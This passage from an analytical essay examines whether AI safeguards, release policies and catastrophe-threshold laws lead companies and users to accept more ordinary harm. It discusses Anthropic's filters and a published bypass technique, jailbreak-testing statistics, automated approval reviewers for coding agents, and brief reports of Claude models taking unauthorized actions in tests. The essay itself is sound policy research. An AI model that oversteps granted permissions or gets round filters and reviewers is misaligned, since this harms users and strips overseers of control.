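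Under the framework, OpenAI already writes reports on what a model can do and how well its safeguards work, and records the Safety Advisory Group's decisions. Researchers could compare the dates of those decisions with changes in other tests. The discussion before the GPT-4o launch would be especially useful. If someone answered the testers' unease by pointing out that the model had passed its severe-harm checks, that would be direct evidence of misplaced confidence. If the discussion covered only the trial users' ratings, the framework probably played no part.

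The California cases may reveal some of these records, because the court is coordinating the exchange of evidence. But the families' lawyers need to show that OpenAI knew or should have known that its chatbot was dangerous. They have little reason to ask whether the company's precautions against biological weapons or cyberattacks made anyone there more willing to take other risks.

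## Anthropic's release of stronger models behind misuse safeguards

Anthropic has said publicly why it held some models back, so its managers' reasons require less guesswork than OpenAI's. In April 2026 it kept a model from the public because it had no filters strong enough to prevent misuse. In June it judged its new filters good enough and released a model of the same class. In November it was holding back newer models because its filters were again not good enough for them.

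### From a promise to pause to a set of goals

Anthropic adopted its Responsible Scaling Policy in September 2023. The policy matched each level of dangerous ability with a set of safeguards, called an AI Safety Level (ASL). ASL-2 was the standard set, and ASL-3 was stricter, mainly for models that could help people with modest resources make chemical or biological weapons. If a model needed safeguards that Anthropic didn't have, the company would pause. *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.2* (2025) committed Anthropic "not to train or deploy models capable of causing catastrophic harm unless" safeguards kept the risk acceptable.

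GovAI points out that this promise always had an escape clause. At first, Anthropic could loosen its restrictions only in an extreme emergency, for example if a reckless developer was about to cause a global catastrophe. From the second version on, it could do so if a rival was about to pass one of the thresholds without equivalent safeguards.

Anthropic activated its ASL-3 safeguards in May 2025 without having established that its models were dangerous. The models passed most of the quick tests of biological knowledge, so Anthropic could no longer argue convincingly that the risk was low. But slower studies, including a large laboratory trial, didn't show that the risk was high. Anthropic built misuse classifiers to meet the ASL-3 standard, and it credits its Responsible Scaling Policy for this.

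In the same month, Anthropic narrowed part of the standard so that ASL-3 security no longer had to stop sophisticated insiders from stealing a model, according to its version history. The company called this a minor revision, and it may only have made the aim realistic. Still, a company that writes its own conditions for release can also change them when they are about to apply.

Version 3, from February 2026, changed much more. Anthropic kept its ASL-3 protections regardless of what its rivals did, but dropped its promise to pause. It moved most of the stricter future safeguards into recommendations for the whole industry and added a nonbinding public roadmap of safety goals. The Next Web's *Anthropic spent six months warning the world about AI* quotes Anthropic's chief science officer, Jared Kaplan, who saw no sense in "unilateral commitments if competitors are blazing ahead".

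Holden Karnofsky, who led the work on version 3, defended it in a post that GovAI discusses. He argued, among other things, that the old policy gave Anthropic a reason not to admit that a model had passed one of the higher thresholds, because it would then have to adopt very costly safeguards or pause. He also thought that sufficient regulation was unlikely and that no one could yet meet the highest standard of security against theft.

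Anthropic argued that a strict promise was too burdensome to keep alone, which is the effect one would expect from competition. None of its reasons is risk compensation, because it didn't argue that its safeguards had become good enough to allow a weaker promise.

The revisions since then have been smaller. In April 2026 Anthropic stated explicitly that it could still pause whenever it saw fit. By version 3.4, in force from July, the thresholds covered chemical and biological weapons, sabotage by AI systems, and the automation of research. Anthropic still leaves lesser harms to its other policies, though it calls catastrophic risks "not the only risks we consider important".

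### Claude Mythos and Claude Fable

Anthropic kept Claude Mythos Preview from the public because of the danger of cyberattacks, which have no threshold of their own in the policy. In internal tests, the model had found thousands of unknown software flaws, some of which human reviewers had missed for decades. On 7 April 2026, Anthropic restricted it to about 50 vetted partners, who could use it to find and repair flaws in important software. The company said it hoped to give everyone a model of this strength once it had safeguards that could reliably prevent misuse. Anthropic made this new conditional commitment, which covers one class of model, six weeks after dropping its general promise to pause.

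Nine weeks later, on 9 June, Anthropic released Claude Fable 5. According to the launch post, its classifiers look for requests about cybersecurity, biology and chemistry, and for attempts to copy the model's abilities by training another model on its answers. When a classifier flags a request, the older, weaker Claude Opus 4.8 answers instead, and the user gets a notice. In the company's early data, more than 95 percent of sessions involved no such switch.

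Soon after the release, on 10 June, someone published a technique on X that was supposed to get past the filters. Two days later the White House barred foreign nationals from using Fable 5 and Mythos 5, the version with fewer safeguards. The ban covered some of Anthropic's employees, and the company switched off both models for everyone. Anthropic said the technique had exposed only "minor, previously known vulnerabilities". Fable 5 was back in use by August.

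Anthropic held several different things back during 2026, and press reports sometimes mix them up:

| When | What Anthropic held back | What would end the restriction |
|---|---|---|
| April | General release of Mythos-class models | Safeguards that reliably prevent misuse |
| June | Fable 5's own answers on cyber topics and most biology and chemistry | More precise filters, or special access for trusted users |
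| Summer | Some training of unreleased models, after two incidents in tests | Better security |
| November | General release of new frontier models | Better misuse classifiers |
| November | Training of the next model, for at least six weeks | Progress on security and alignment |

### Whether fear was holding Anthropic back

Risk compensation can occur only if fear of harm is actually holding a company back. In 2024, a reader of Trammell's post could plausibly argue that this was not true of any AI company, but it was clearly true of Anthropic in 2026. Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026) gives the company's objective as getting the model's abilities to "as many of our users as possible, as quickly as possible". Anthropic feared misuse, but it released Fable 5 as soon as it had a filter it trusted. It accepted a crude filter that blocked almost all biology questions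 because waiting for a more precise one would have delayed the release by weeks or months.

But the price had changed since April as well as the filter. Mythos 5, the same underlying model as Fable 5, cost users substantially less than Mythos Preview had. Anthropic also expected very high demand and gave subscribers access in stages. A company short of computing power might have waited for a cheaper model anyway, so we can't attribute the whole nine-week wait to fear.

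Amodei named the filters as the reason for the November pause, which makes it a clearer case in this respect. In the same passage, which Johnson quotes, he wrote that Anthropic had also limited its employees' use of one model while it strengthened its monitoring.

The cost of this restraint is harder to estimate. Amodei writes that Anthropic has at many points given up revenue or much of its commercial lead to stay true to its mission. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, replies that the company sometimes does the right thing at a near-term cost and sometimes doesn't. Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic hits pause on the release of its next AI model*, reports that the company's shares rose roughly 7 percent at the opening after Amodei's announcement. If caution pleases investors, it costs a company less than the lost sales suggest, but one morning's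 price is weak evidence, especially for shares that had been trading for less than two weeks.

By September, Anthropic and OpenAI were both giving some models to selected partners first, slowing some releases and pausing some training, but "neither is stopping," according to Axios' *Anthropic paused some AI training after Claude took unauthorized actions* (2026). OpenAI had held its Astra model back for several weeks. Delays on record at the leading companies have mostly lasted weeks or a few months.

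How much moderate harm a filter can be responsible for depends on how long the release would have been delayed without it. Suppose a new model causes 100 more units of ordinary harm a week than the one it replaces. If a filter brings the release forward by nine weeks, it adds 900 units, because the model would have been out after that anyway. If the company would never have released the model without the filter, the filter adds 100 units a week for as long as people use the model. Anthropic's estimate of weeks or months suggests that the crude biology filter is closer to the first case. But if every new model comes out nine weeks sooner, users always have each model nine weeks early, and the extra harm continues.

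Catastrophe risk may have risen between April and June as well. While only about 50 partners had a Mythos-class model, hardly anyone else could misuse one. After the release, millions could try, and no filter is perfect. Trammell's developer likewise starts deploying and accepting some danger only once there is enough safety work. The filter made Fable 5 much safer than an unfiltered release, but probably not safer than no release. That comparison leaves out rivals, who might have released something just as strong with weaker filters.

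### A better filter for the same model

On 7 August Anthropic replaced Fable 5's biology filter with a more precise one. The model stayed the same, so this is a rare case of a company changing a safeguard without also having a stronger product to sell. In Anthropic's tests, the new filter sent about 85 percent fewer biology questions to the weaker model than the June filter did, and Fable 5 now answers those questions itself.

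Anthropic used a better safeguard to allow wider use, but this didn't necessarily reduce safety, because a filter can block fewer harmless requests without letting through more dangerous ones. Anthropic reports that the new filter still generally catches harmful requests and dual-use research. It doesn't report the share of dangerous requests that each version misses, so nobody outside the company can calculate how much of the safety gain, if any, was offset by wider use.

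The change also affected ordinary medical advice. The filter Anthropic launched in June for questions about pathogens was so broad that it often caught people asking about their symptoms or lab results. Anthropic sent these questions to a weaker model, but after August many more of them reached Fable 5. If the stronger model makes fewer mistakes, the wider access reduces harm. Suppose people ask a million health questions a month, and the weaker model gets 4 percent wrong and the stronger one 3 percent. Wrong answers fall from 40,000 to 30,000, and people would have to ask a third more questions to bring the total back to 40,000. They might also trust the answers more and see a doctor less, which a count of wrong answers wouldn't show.

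Anthropic also relaxed a cyber filter for Fable 5.1, a later model. Fable 5.1 lets users look for vulnerabilities in source code, which the filters on Fable 5 had blocked. There is a good argument for this change, because defenders need to find flaws in order to fix them. But cyber misuse is one of the severe dangers, and the system card, in which Anthropic reports its tests of the model, describes cyber abilities at least equal to those of Mythos 5.

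### The case for safeguards as a condition of release

People who favour conditional commitments see a release that follows a safeguard as a sign that the policy worked, because the commitment is meant to let people have a useful model once certain precautions are in place. If no release followed, the policy would be a ban. The benefits of release may also be large. Anthropic reports that Mythos 5 made parts of its drug design work about ten times faster and produced strong candidates for nine of 14 target proteins. Biologists couldn't use the public version for that kind of work, but everybody else got nearly the full model, and blocked users got a weaker answer instead of a refusal.

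The condition also gives a company a strong reason to build the safeguard. A safety team is harder to ignore when its unfinished filter is delaying the year's main product than when it is just asking for more staff. Amodei made a similar point about regulation in November, when he wrote that he was open to limits on computing power but preferred rules that block a model until its safeguards are ready, because these encourage companies to develop safer technology.

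Delaying a public release can be useful in itself. From April to June, Anthropic's partners could look for flaws in widely used software before the public got a similar model. Some of the protection against cyberattacks in June therefore came from software repairs, which would remain even if someone broke the filter.

Anthropic also argues in version 3.4 of its policy that if careful developers stop while others continue, those with the weakest protections will set the pace of development. This argument could justify almost any release. The policy partly addresses this problem by requiring Anthropic's board and its Long-Term Benefit Trust, an oversight body, to approve any risk report in which a comparison with rivals is a major factor in the decision to proceed.

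Anthropic promises to publish these risk reports every three to six months, and each must explain whether the benefits of its models justify the risks. The reports are the best answer to the charge that the company looks only at whether a filter exists. GovAI's reviewers, Sophie Williams and Jonas Freund, disliked version 3 at first because they thought dropping the promise to pause made the release of unacceptably risky models more likely. They came to see it more favourably, largely because of the reports and the roadmap, and because they preferred an honest policy to a promise the company wouldn't keep. Their main remaining complaint is that Anthropic still sets its own goals, judges its own progress and decides what to leave out of the public version.

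But it matters more here that the list of required contents for the reports does not include ordinary harm. The policy requires the reports to cover catastrophic risks and to weigh the risks they identify against the benefits. Suppose a release brings 100 units of benefit, 20 of expected catastrophic harm and 90 of ordinary harm. A report that compares only the first two would show a net gain of 80, although the release leaves people worse off by 10. Anthropic is free to include ordinary harm, and the benefits of most models may well exceed both kinds of harm. But a comparison that leaves out ordinary harm will tend to favour release.

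### How much confidence the filters deserve

Some critics think the frameworks overstate how well companies understand even the catastrophic risks. *Existing Safety Frameworks Imply Unreasonable Confidence*, by Collman, Rogero and Brewer, examines five frameworks, including Anthropic's policy as of March 2025. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which has long warned that advanced AI could wipe out humanity, published the essay as the three writers' own view.

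Collman and his co-authors argue that companies treat a test result as the most a model can do, when it shows only the least, since someone may later get more out of the model. They also expect protections against jailbreaks (tricks that get a model to ignore its restrictions) to fail within days or even minutes of a release. They want an estimate of the total danger that includes dangers nobody has thought of yet, but none of the five companies put a probability on catastrophe or stated how much remaining risk it would accept. Collman and his co-authors also object that Anthropic removed an early commitment to arrange its finances so that it could afford a pause.

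Version 3, which came later, answers some of this by requiring the risk reports to assess overall risk. But the authors' doubts about filters still apply. Axios' *Anthropic releases Mythos-level model for general use* (2026) notes that Anthropic went from thinking no existing safeguards were sufficient to releasing a public version in less than three months.

In Anthropic's tests of the new filters, outsiders competing for rewards spent more than 1,000 hours without finding a universal jailbreak, meaning one that makes a model behave as if it had no safeguards. The UK's AI Security Institute made some progress towards one in a short test. The outsiders' results are real evidence that the filters are strong, but they don't rule out a fair number of failures. If testers find universal jailbreaks at random, at an average rate of three per 1,000 hours, they will find none in about 5 percent of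 1,000-hour tests. At that rate, attackers who spent 100,000 hours would find about 300. Anthropic thinks it probably can't prevent every universal jailbreak. It aims to make them so slow and expensive to find that it can catch them before many people use them.

The technique that appeared on X a day after the launch fits the critics' prediction about timing. It fits their prediction about failure only if Anthropic was wrong to call the results minor, and the government evidently took them more seriously than Anthropic did.

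If the filters are weaker than Anthropic believes, its releases reflect a false sense of security as well as any deliberate trade. Both kinds of harm would go up, and the company wouldn't notice the increase in the more serious kind until someone exploited the weakness. The November pause is some evidence against this, because Anthropic found its filters inadequate then and so doesn't always trust them. Anthropic has also given outside evaluators, including METR, the kind of access its employees have, which should make a weak filter harder to overlook.

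Mowshowitz considers even Anthropic's best practices "woefully inadequate" for future AI systems. He is less worried about present systems, and thinks that in practice safeguards solve most of their problems, "leaving the economic and social impacts". Those impacts are largely the harms that fall below a catastrophe threshold.

### Ordinary harm after the Fable 5 release

Anthropic's policy doesn't cover ordinary failures, so we can infer almost nothing from Fable 5's meeting the company's standard for release about how much ordinary harm the model does.

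The safety figures in Anthropic's launch post and August update don't settle the matter either, because they cover jailbreaks, fallbacks to the weaker model and misbehaviour in tests, but not wrong answers or lost work among users. The closest measure is an automated assessment of behaviour such as deception and helping users with misuse. Mythos 5 showed about as little of this as Opus 4.8 did, and Anthropic expects the same of Fable 5. If that holds outside the tests, the total harm depends mainly on how much work people give the new model and how important that work is. Fable 5 can keep working on a long task for much longer than earlier models, so people may well give it bigger jobs without supervision, where one mistake does more damage.

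Some lesser harms were recorded after the release, but they came from the safeguards and the government's order, not from bolder deployment. Legitimate biologists could no longer get the model's help in their own field. Customers around the world lost access to both models in June. A hidden safeguard also made Fable 5 less useful to people developing advanced AI models, as Willison (2026) pointed out in *If Claude Fable stops helping you, you'll never know*. A user with an innocent project could have received poor help without learning why. In a later version of the system card, Anthropic reports replacing this safeguard with a fallback to an Opus model, like the ones for biology and cybersecurity.

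When incidents over the summer made the severe risks look worse and led Anthropic to pause some training, the company became more cautious with its ordinary products too. Axios reports that it moved around 150 product engineers to security, reliability and privacy work, and that product teams stopped developing new features for a time. Risk compensation would predict this, since it should work in both directions, but a company would probably also become more cautious to repair its reputation. The incidents themselves are less informative, because they involved models being tested without their normal cyber safeguards and so don't measure the effect of the public release.

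Anthropic could learn more from the August update, after which many health questions began to reach the stronger model, by having doctors rate a sample of answers to such questions from the weeks before and after. It would have to allow for changes in what people asked and in the weaker model, since Opus 5 had replaced Opus 4.8 as the weaker model by then. If the share of wrong answers fell and people asked about the same things as before, the better filter reduced moderate harm. If people began to bring more serious problems, the doctors would see that too. Anthropic keeps records of business customers' Fable 5 traffic for only 30 days in almost all cases, so it would need to plan the comparison in advance for the next such update.

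## Laws that begin at a catastrophe threshold

OpenAI and Anthropic chose their own catastrophe thresholds and can change them. California wrote one into law in September 2025 with Senate Bill 53 (SB 53), and New York and the European Union have adopted similar rules. These laws could affect lesser harms by not covering them, by changing how much companies invest in safety, or by making legislators less interested in other rules.

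### What California requires

SB 53 covers developers of frontier models, meaning general-purpose models trained with more than 10^26 computing operations. Most of its duties apply only to developers with annual revenue above $500 million. The text is available in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), an entry in a database of AI laws. A catastrophic risk, under its definition, is a foreseeable risk that a model will materially contribute to killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in property damage. The harm must come from "a single incident". In that incident, the model must also be doing one of the following:

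- giving expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon;
- acting without meaningful human oversight in a cyberattack, or in a way that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a person did it;
- evading the control of its developer or user.

Large developers must publish a framework for managing these risks and follow it. When they release a new model, they must publish a summary of their risk assessments. They must report critical safety incidents to the state's Office of Emergency Services within 15 days. A single death can count as such an incident only if it results from a loss of control or from someone stealing or tampering with the model's weights. The attorney general can seek up to $1 million per violation, which is less than 0.2 percent of a large developer's annual revenue.

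SB 53 sets no maximum level of risk and doesn't require any particular filter. Each company sets its own thresholds and safeguards. It can be fined for breaking a conditional commitment, but it can weaken that commitment without a fine if it publishes the new version and a justification within 30 days. The legislature noted that the major developers already had frameworks. The law has probably not made them much bolder, since it mostly requires them to describe and carry out precautions they had already chosen.

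California's SB 53 leaves lesser harms to other laws. Its duties add to existing ones and don't limit anyone's existing rights or remedies, so complying with it doesn't make a company immune from a lawsuit over a wrong drug dose. It overrides city and county rules adopted since the start of 2025 only where they govern how frontier developers manage catastrophic risk. Each year a state agency must recommend updates to the definitions of a frontier model and a frontier developer, but it isn't required to do the same for the definition of catastrophic risk.

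### New York and the European Union

New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act takes effect on 1 January 2027. Governor Kathy Hochul signed a first version in December 2025, although she thought it would impose "broad compliance obligations on large-scale models without adequate specificity", as quoted in Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026). The threshold was then 100 deaths or $1 billion in damages, according to the law firm's earlier summary, *New York Enacts RAISE Act for AI Transparency Amid Federal Preemption Debate* (2025).

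Hochul signed the final version of New York's RAISE Act in March 2026. According to Wiley's *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026), it adopts nearly all of California's definition, including the 50-person threshold and the requirement that the harm come from a single incident. Developers must report critical safety incidents within 72 hours, much sooner than in California. But according to Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act to Align More Closely with California*, the maximum fine for a first violation fell from $10 million to $1 million.

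The European Union defines its threshold more loosely, with no minimum number of deaths. Its AI Act imposes duties on companies whose models pose "systemic risk", and the European Commission's *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (2025) is a voluntary way to show compliance. A risk is systemic if it is specific to the most capable models, can spread at scale, and has a significant impact on the EU market, either because the models reach so many people or because of effects on public health, safety, fundamental rights or society as a whole.

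Every company that signs the code must examine four systemic risks: weapons of mass destruction, loss of control, large cyberattacks and harmful manipulation. The manipulation category resembles the persuasion category that OpenAI had dropped from its framework three months earlier. But it concerns efforts to sway large populations or powerful decision-makers, so it would not obviously include a chatbot that flatters one troubled user. Signatories must also look for other systemic risks, and must consider examples such as threats to public mental health, privacy and non-discrimination. If a company finds a risk unacceptable, it must add safeguards and assess the model again, though it sets its own criteria for acceptable risk.

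### A thousand separate deaths

Suppose a popular model sometimes gives people the wrong drug dose, and 1,000 of them die in a year, each after a different conversation.

| | California | New York, from 2027 | EU code |
|---|---|---|---|
| Do the deaths make this a catastrophic or systemic risk? | No | No | Possibly |
| Must the developer report the deaths? | No | No | Yes |
| Would a chemical attack that killed 60 people with the model's expert help count? | Yes | Yes | Yes |

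In California and New York, the deaths don't count because no single incident kills more than 50 people. Removing the single-incident wording would not be enough to include them, because the harm must also involve a weapon, one of the listed crimes or an escape from control, and a mistaken dose involves none of these. Even a faulty update to hospital software that gave all 1,000 patients the wrong dose on the same night would probably fall outside the definition. The victims' families could still sue under ordinary law, as families have sued OpenAI over ChatGPT.

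A company that has signed the EU code must report a death within 10 days of learning that its model led, or probably led, to it. At 1,000 deaths a year, there would be about 27 every 10 days, and the company could combine similar cases in one report. It would also have to investigate the root cause and report any pattern it found. However, the code would require it to reduce the danger only if wrong doses counted as a systemic risk. The company might argue that they don't, because older and weaker models make the same mistakes. European officials would at least know about the deaths, whereas Californian officials might first learn of them from the news.

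### How lesser harms could lead to a catastrophe

The single-incident wording matches a common way of thinking about the worst risks from AI. Atoosa Kasirzadeh's *Two Types of AI Existential Risk* (2024) quotes the philosopher Toby Ord, who takes a catastrophe to be one decisive event "rather than any combination of events that is bad in sum". Kasirzadeh argues that disaster could also come gradually. On her accumulative hypothesis, many smaller disruptions caused by AI weaken society until a shock that it could once have survived causes an irreversible collapse.

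A thousand deaths from wrong doses would be terrible but would not come close to such a collapse. Kasirzadeh claims that different harms can make one another worse, so that together they do more damage than the sum of each alone. In her scenario for 2040, fake videos and propaganda have made people distrust what they read, automation has put many out of work, and criminals can easily take over insecure household devices. Then an AI-driven cyberattack shuts down power grids on three continents. Markets crash, people don't trust official information, and governments are too busy with unrest at home to work together, while regional conflicts grow into larger wars.

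The argument depends on whether society repairs the damage as fast as it occurs. Suppose a country can recover from any shock smaller than 100 units. Smaller harms reduce that limit by 5 units a year, and repairs restore 3. After 20 years, the limit has fallen to 60, so a shock of 60 is enough to ruin the country. If repairs restored 5 units a year, the limit would stay at 100.

Kasirzadeh answers two objections to her hypothesis. The first is that civilizations have collapsed before without ending humanity or its prospects. She replies that today's world is far more interconnected, and points to how quickly COVID-19 became a global emergency. But the world recovered from the pandemic, so it is poor evidence for a permanent collapse. The second objection is that nobody can predict how so many small effects will combine. She thinks this is a reason to monitor them and look for early warning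 signs. But she doesn't try to locate the critical thresholds, so her hypothesis is hard to test for now.

Catastrophe laws could still help in Kasirzadeh's scenario, because SB 53 is aimed at events like an AI-driven attack on power grids. But preventing the attack would not make society any less fragile when the next shock came. She therefore recommends combining central oversight of the most advanced AI with a network of bodies that monitor particular sectors and share their findings.

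If she is right, a catastrophe safeguard could partly defeat its own purpose even if nobody ever bypassed it. A company that released its models more widely because of the safeguard would add to the lesser harms that make society fragile. This link between small and large harms would be slower and less direct than the escalation of a border clash into nuclear war.

### The case for a high threshold

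The Frontier Model Forum, an industry group whose members include OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta, defends keeping company frameworks narrow. Its *Risk Taxonomy and Thresholds for Frontier AI Frameworks* (2025) says that many developers already manage a broad range of risks through other policies, and that frameworks add scrutiny for the few dangers that ordinary methods may not handle. The Forum's criteria for these dangers nearly match OpenAI's. Separating these dangers from lesser risks lets a company match its effort to the likelihood and size of each.

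The same reasoning can support a high threshold in law. If California required a report on every wrong answer, officials might overlook a report of stolen model weights among thousands of others. Lawsuits also deter ordinary harms better than catastrophes, because a company can compensate the family of someone who took a wrong dose, but no company could pay for a pandemic. Legislators therefore have good reason to require precautions against pandemics in advance and to rely more on the courts for ordinary harms.

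This defence works only if other policies control the lesser harms. OpenAI admitted that its review of GPT-4o's general behaviour had been less robust than its review of the severe risks it tracked. Broader rules would also cost the Forum's members money, so they have an interest in concluding that the existing rules are sufficient.

High thresholds can also allow small risks to build up into large ones. The Frontier Model Forum itself warns of "risk creep", in which each new model adds too little danger to cross a threshold but many models together add a lot. If ten models in turn each raise the chance of some disaster by 2 percent of its current level, the chance ends up about 22 percent higher. The Forum is concerned with severe risks, but the risk of wrong drug doses can build up in the same way, and more easily, because no threshold applies to them.

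The size of the threshold is partly arbitrary too. Britain's national risk register, which the Forum cites, calls an event catastrophic if it kills more than 1,000 people, 20 times California's threshold of 50. The choice between the two numbers makes no difference for the wrong doses, though, as long as all the deaths must come from one event.

### Why a weak safety rule can backfire

Laws can also affect lesser harms through the companies that adapt AI models for particular uses. In the crowding-out model mentioned earlier, from *The Backfiring Effect of Weak AI Safety Regulation* by Laufer, Kleinberg and Heidari, a developer builds a product and a specialist then adapts it, for example for hospitals. Each firm can make the product safer and better, and they share the revenue. A regulator can set a safety floor, or minimum level of safety, for either firm or both.

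In their simplest example, each unit of safety in the final product brings in one unit of revenue, which the two firms split equally. (Performance works the same way and doesn't affect the choice of safety here.) Adding an amount of safety x costs a firm x² and earns it x/2. Without regulation, each firm therefore does best to add 0.25, which gives the product a safety level of 0.5.

Now suppose the regulator requires the specialist to sell a product with a safety level of at least 0.4. The product already exceeds this standard at 0.5, but the rule lowers its safety level to 0.4. The developer can now skip safety work altogether, because the specialist will have to provide the full 0.4. The developer then receives 0.2 without contributing to safety, slightly more than the 0.19 it earned from safety before.

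| Safety floor | Developer adds | Specialist adds | Final safety | Developer's profit from safety | Specialist's profit from safety |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.50 | 0.19 | 0.19 |
| 0.4, specialist only | 0 | 0.40 | 0.40 | 0.20 | 0.04 |
| 0.6, specialist only | 0 | 0.60 | 0.60 | 0.30 | −0.06 |
| 0.5 for the developer, 1.0 for the final product | 0.50 | 0.50 | 1.00 | 0.25 | 0.25 |

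In this example, a floor on the specialist alone backfires if it is between 0.375 and 0.5. A floor of 0.6 makes the product safer than it would be without regulation, but the specialist does all the safety work. It loses money on safety and stays in business only because it also earns money from performance. A floor on the developer alone never backfires.

With adequate legal safety floors for both firms, the product becomes twice as safe and both earn more than they did without regulation. Each firm pays the full cost of its own safety work but gets only half of the revenue from it, so without rules both do too little. They could promise each other to do more, but without a legal floor, the specialist would gain by breaking its promise once the developer had done its part.

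This is free-riding rather than risk compensation, because the developer doesn't think the product has become safer. Telling it more about the dangers would therefore not help. Laufer and his co-authors prove that some weak floors on the specialist backfire in a broad class of such games, provided both firms would invest in safety and performance without regulation. They also find that floors on both firms can benefit everyone under similar conditions.

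SB 53 applies to developers and doesn't set a minimum level of safety, so it isn't a weak floor of this kind. The danger would come from combining it with other rules. Suppose a state regulates developers only for catastrophes and makes their customers, such as hospitals and app companies, responsible for all other harms. Only the customers, who are the specialists in the theoretical model, would then have to meet a minimum standard for preventing wrong drug doses, and developers might leave more of that work to them. It's unclear how much more, because a developer that also sells directly to the public has its own reasons to prevent wrong doses. The theoretical model also treats safety as a single number, so it can't represent a law that reduces catastrophic harm while increasing lesser harm.

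### Whether catastrophe laws weaken the case for other rules

There is little sign that California's catastrophe law, SB 53, held back other AI regulation in 2025, though such a law may make legislators feel that they have dealt with AI, and companies may cite it when they oppose further rules. Latham & Watkins' *California Assumes Role as Lead US Regulator of AI* (2025) counts more than a dozen AI laws enacted in the state that year. One of them, SB 243, became law two weeks after SB 53. It requires companies that offer companion chatbots to have a procedure for users who express suicidal thoughts and to remind children to take breaks. People harmed by a violation can sue.

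On the same day, Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed AB 1064, a stricter bill that would have kept children away from many such chatbots. He objected that the bill was broad enough that it might ban children from using them altogether. His objection had nothing to do with SB 53, but he might have found the veto harder to defend if he had signed no other AI laws that autumn. SB 243 could also have made the veto easier to defend, probably more than SB 53 did, because it too protects children from chatbots.

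Other states have also concentrated on lesser harms. Fisher Phillips' *New York Governor Signs Sweeping AI Safety Law* describes the RAISE Act as unusual because most state AI laws and proposals deal with bias, discrimination or consumer deception. In October 2025 the law firm ZwillGen (2025) noted that some states were focusing on companion chatbots and mental health treatment while others considered bills like SB 53. In 2026 nine states sued OpenAI over ChatGPT, and neither California nor New York was among them. Their absence is consistent with catastrophe laws making officials less eager to act on lesser harms, but two states are too few to establish a pattern, and they differ from the other nine in many ways.

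A national law could reduce protection against lesser harms more directly. Wiley reports that the Trump administration wants to replace differing state AI laws with comprehensive federal legislation. If Congress regulated only catastrophes but overrode all state AI laws, state rules on companion chatbots would disappear even if people were still as worried about those chatbots. Congress could avoid this by following SB 53, which overrides local rules only on the subject it regulates.

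These laws will also affect how much anyone can learn about moderate harm. From January 2027, California must publish a yearly summary of the critical safety incidents it has reviewed. If better safeguards prevent such incidents but companies respond by releasing models that give more wrong drug doses, the summary will show only the drop in critical incidents. The EU's reports on individual deaths could show both changes, although better detection could also raise the number of reports.

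## How users respond to sandboxes, approval prompts and stop buttons

Laws and company policies affect which AI systems reach the public, but users decide how much to trust them with. This decision matters most for agents, AI systems that take actions such as running programs or sending email. If an agent working unattended deletes files, they are often the user's own. Users therefore have more reason than developers to avoid moderate harm, although some of it can fall on others, such as customers who rely on faulty code.

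### What a sandbox limits

Claude Code, Anthropic's agent for programmers, could read files by default but needed the user's permission to change them or run most commands (Anthropic, *Beyond permission prompts*, 2025). To get a bug fixed, a programmer might have to approve an edit, then a test, then the installation of a missing package.

A sandbox is a restricted workspace that makes many approval prompts unnecessary. According to Anthropic's *Sandboxing*, commands in Claude Code's sandbox can by default change files only inside the project folder and connect only to approved internet addresses, though they can read most files on the computer. Commands that stay within these limits run without the user's approval in one mode but still need it in the other. OpenAI says its coding agent, Codex, also combines a sandbox that limits what the agent can do with an approval policy that determines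 when it must ask.

The sandbox protects the rest of the computer much better than it protects the project. An agent can still overwrite a day's work inside the project folder. Programmers usually store earlier versions of their files, but they can't recover changes they never stored. The sandbox also doesn't check the quality of the code. An agent can write a payment page with a security hole without breaking the sandbox's limits, and the hole does its damage after the programmer publishes the page. So a sandbox works somewhat like a catastrophe safeguard, because it blocks some of the worst outcomes for the user and leaves many lesser ones possible.

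### What the companies' usage data show

Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) compares new and experienced users of Claude Code. People with fewer than 50 sessions let the agent run without any manual approval in about 20 percent of sessions, while those with 750 sessions did so in over 40 percent. Yet experienced users also interrupted the agent more often, in about 9 percent of turns compared with 5 percent for new users. (A turn runs from when the agent starts working to when it stops.) The longest turns nearly doubled in length between October 2025 and January 2026, from under 25 minutes to over 45, while the typical turn stayed at about 45 seconds.

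Anthropic infers that experienced users still supervise, but differently. This is plausible, because someone who approves every step can refuse the next one and so seldom needs to interrupt. But a higher rate per turn doesn't mean closer attention. If turns last one minute for a new user and five minutes for an experienced one, then at the rates above the new user interrupts once every 20 minutes and the experienced user once every 56. Many interruptions also have little to do with danger. Users most often interrupted to supply missing information or corrections, and next most often because the agent was slow or doing too much.

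People who reach 750 sessions liked the agent enough to keep using it, and may have trusted it more from the start. Individual users therefore probably change less than the rise from 20 to 40 percent suggests.

The sandbox reduced permission prompts by 84 percent, according to Anthropic's *How we contain Claude across products*. The drop reflects how often the software prompts users, so it isn't evidence that they became bolder.

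Companies have since handed most of the remaining approval decisions to a second AI model, which allows or blocks risky actions. *Auto-review of agent actions without synchronous human oversight* (Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues, 2026) reports that Codex stops for human approval about 200 times less often with such a reviewer. In the paper's illustration, 9,280 of 10,000 actions stay inside the sandbox and 720 go to the reviewer, which blocks seven. Three of those seven reach the user. *Governing agent autonomy with Auto-review* (Gomes and McPeak) reports that at Cursor, which makes a programming tool, about 7 percent of chats that used its reviewer had any interruption.

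### Risk compensation, learned trust or fatigue

Users might approve more requests because they have come to trust the agent or are tired of being asked, but it is risk compensation only if they approve more because a safeguard has made mistakes less harmful.

Anthropic made its automatic reviewer, called auto mode, the default for many Claude Code users in August 2026. *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that users had been approving 97 percent of approval prompts. Most prompts are probably harmless, so even a careful user would approve nearly all of them. To measure attention, the company hired 1,053 testers through a research vendor and replaced one prompt in each session with a clearly dangerous command. Only 13.6 percent of the testers refused it. The refusal rate was about 17 percent early in a session and about 5 percent after 50 or more prompts.

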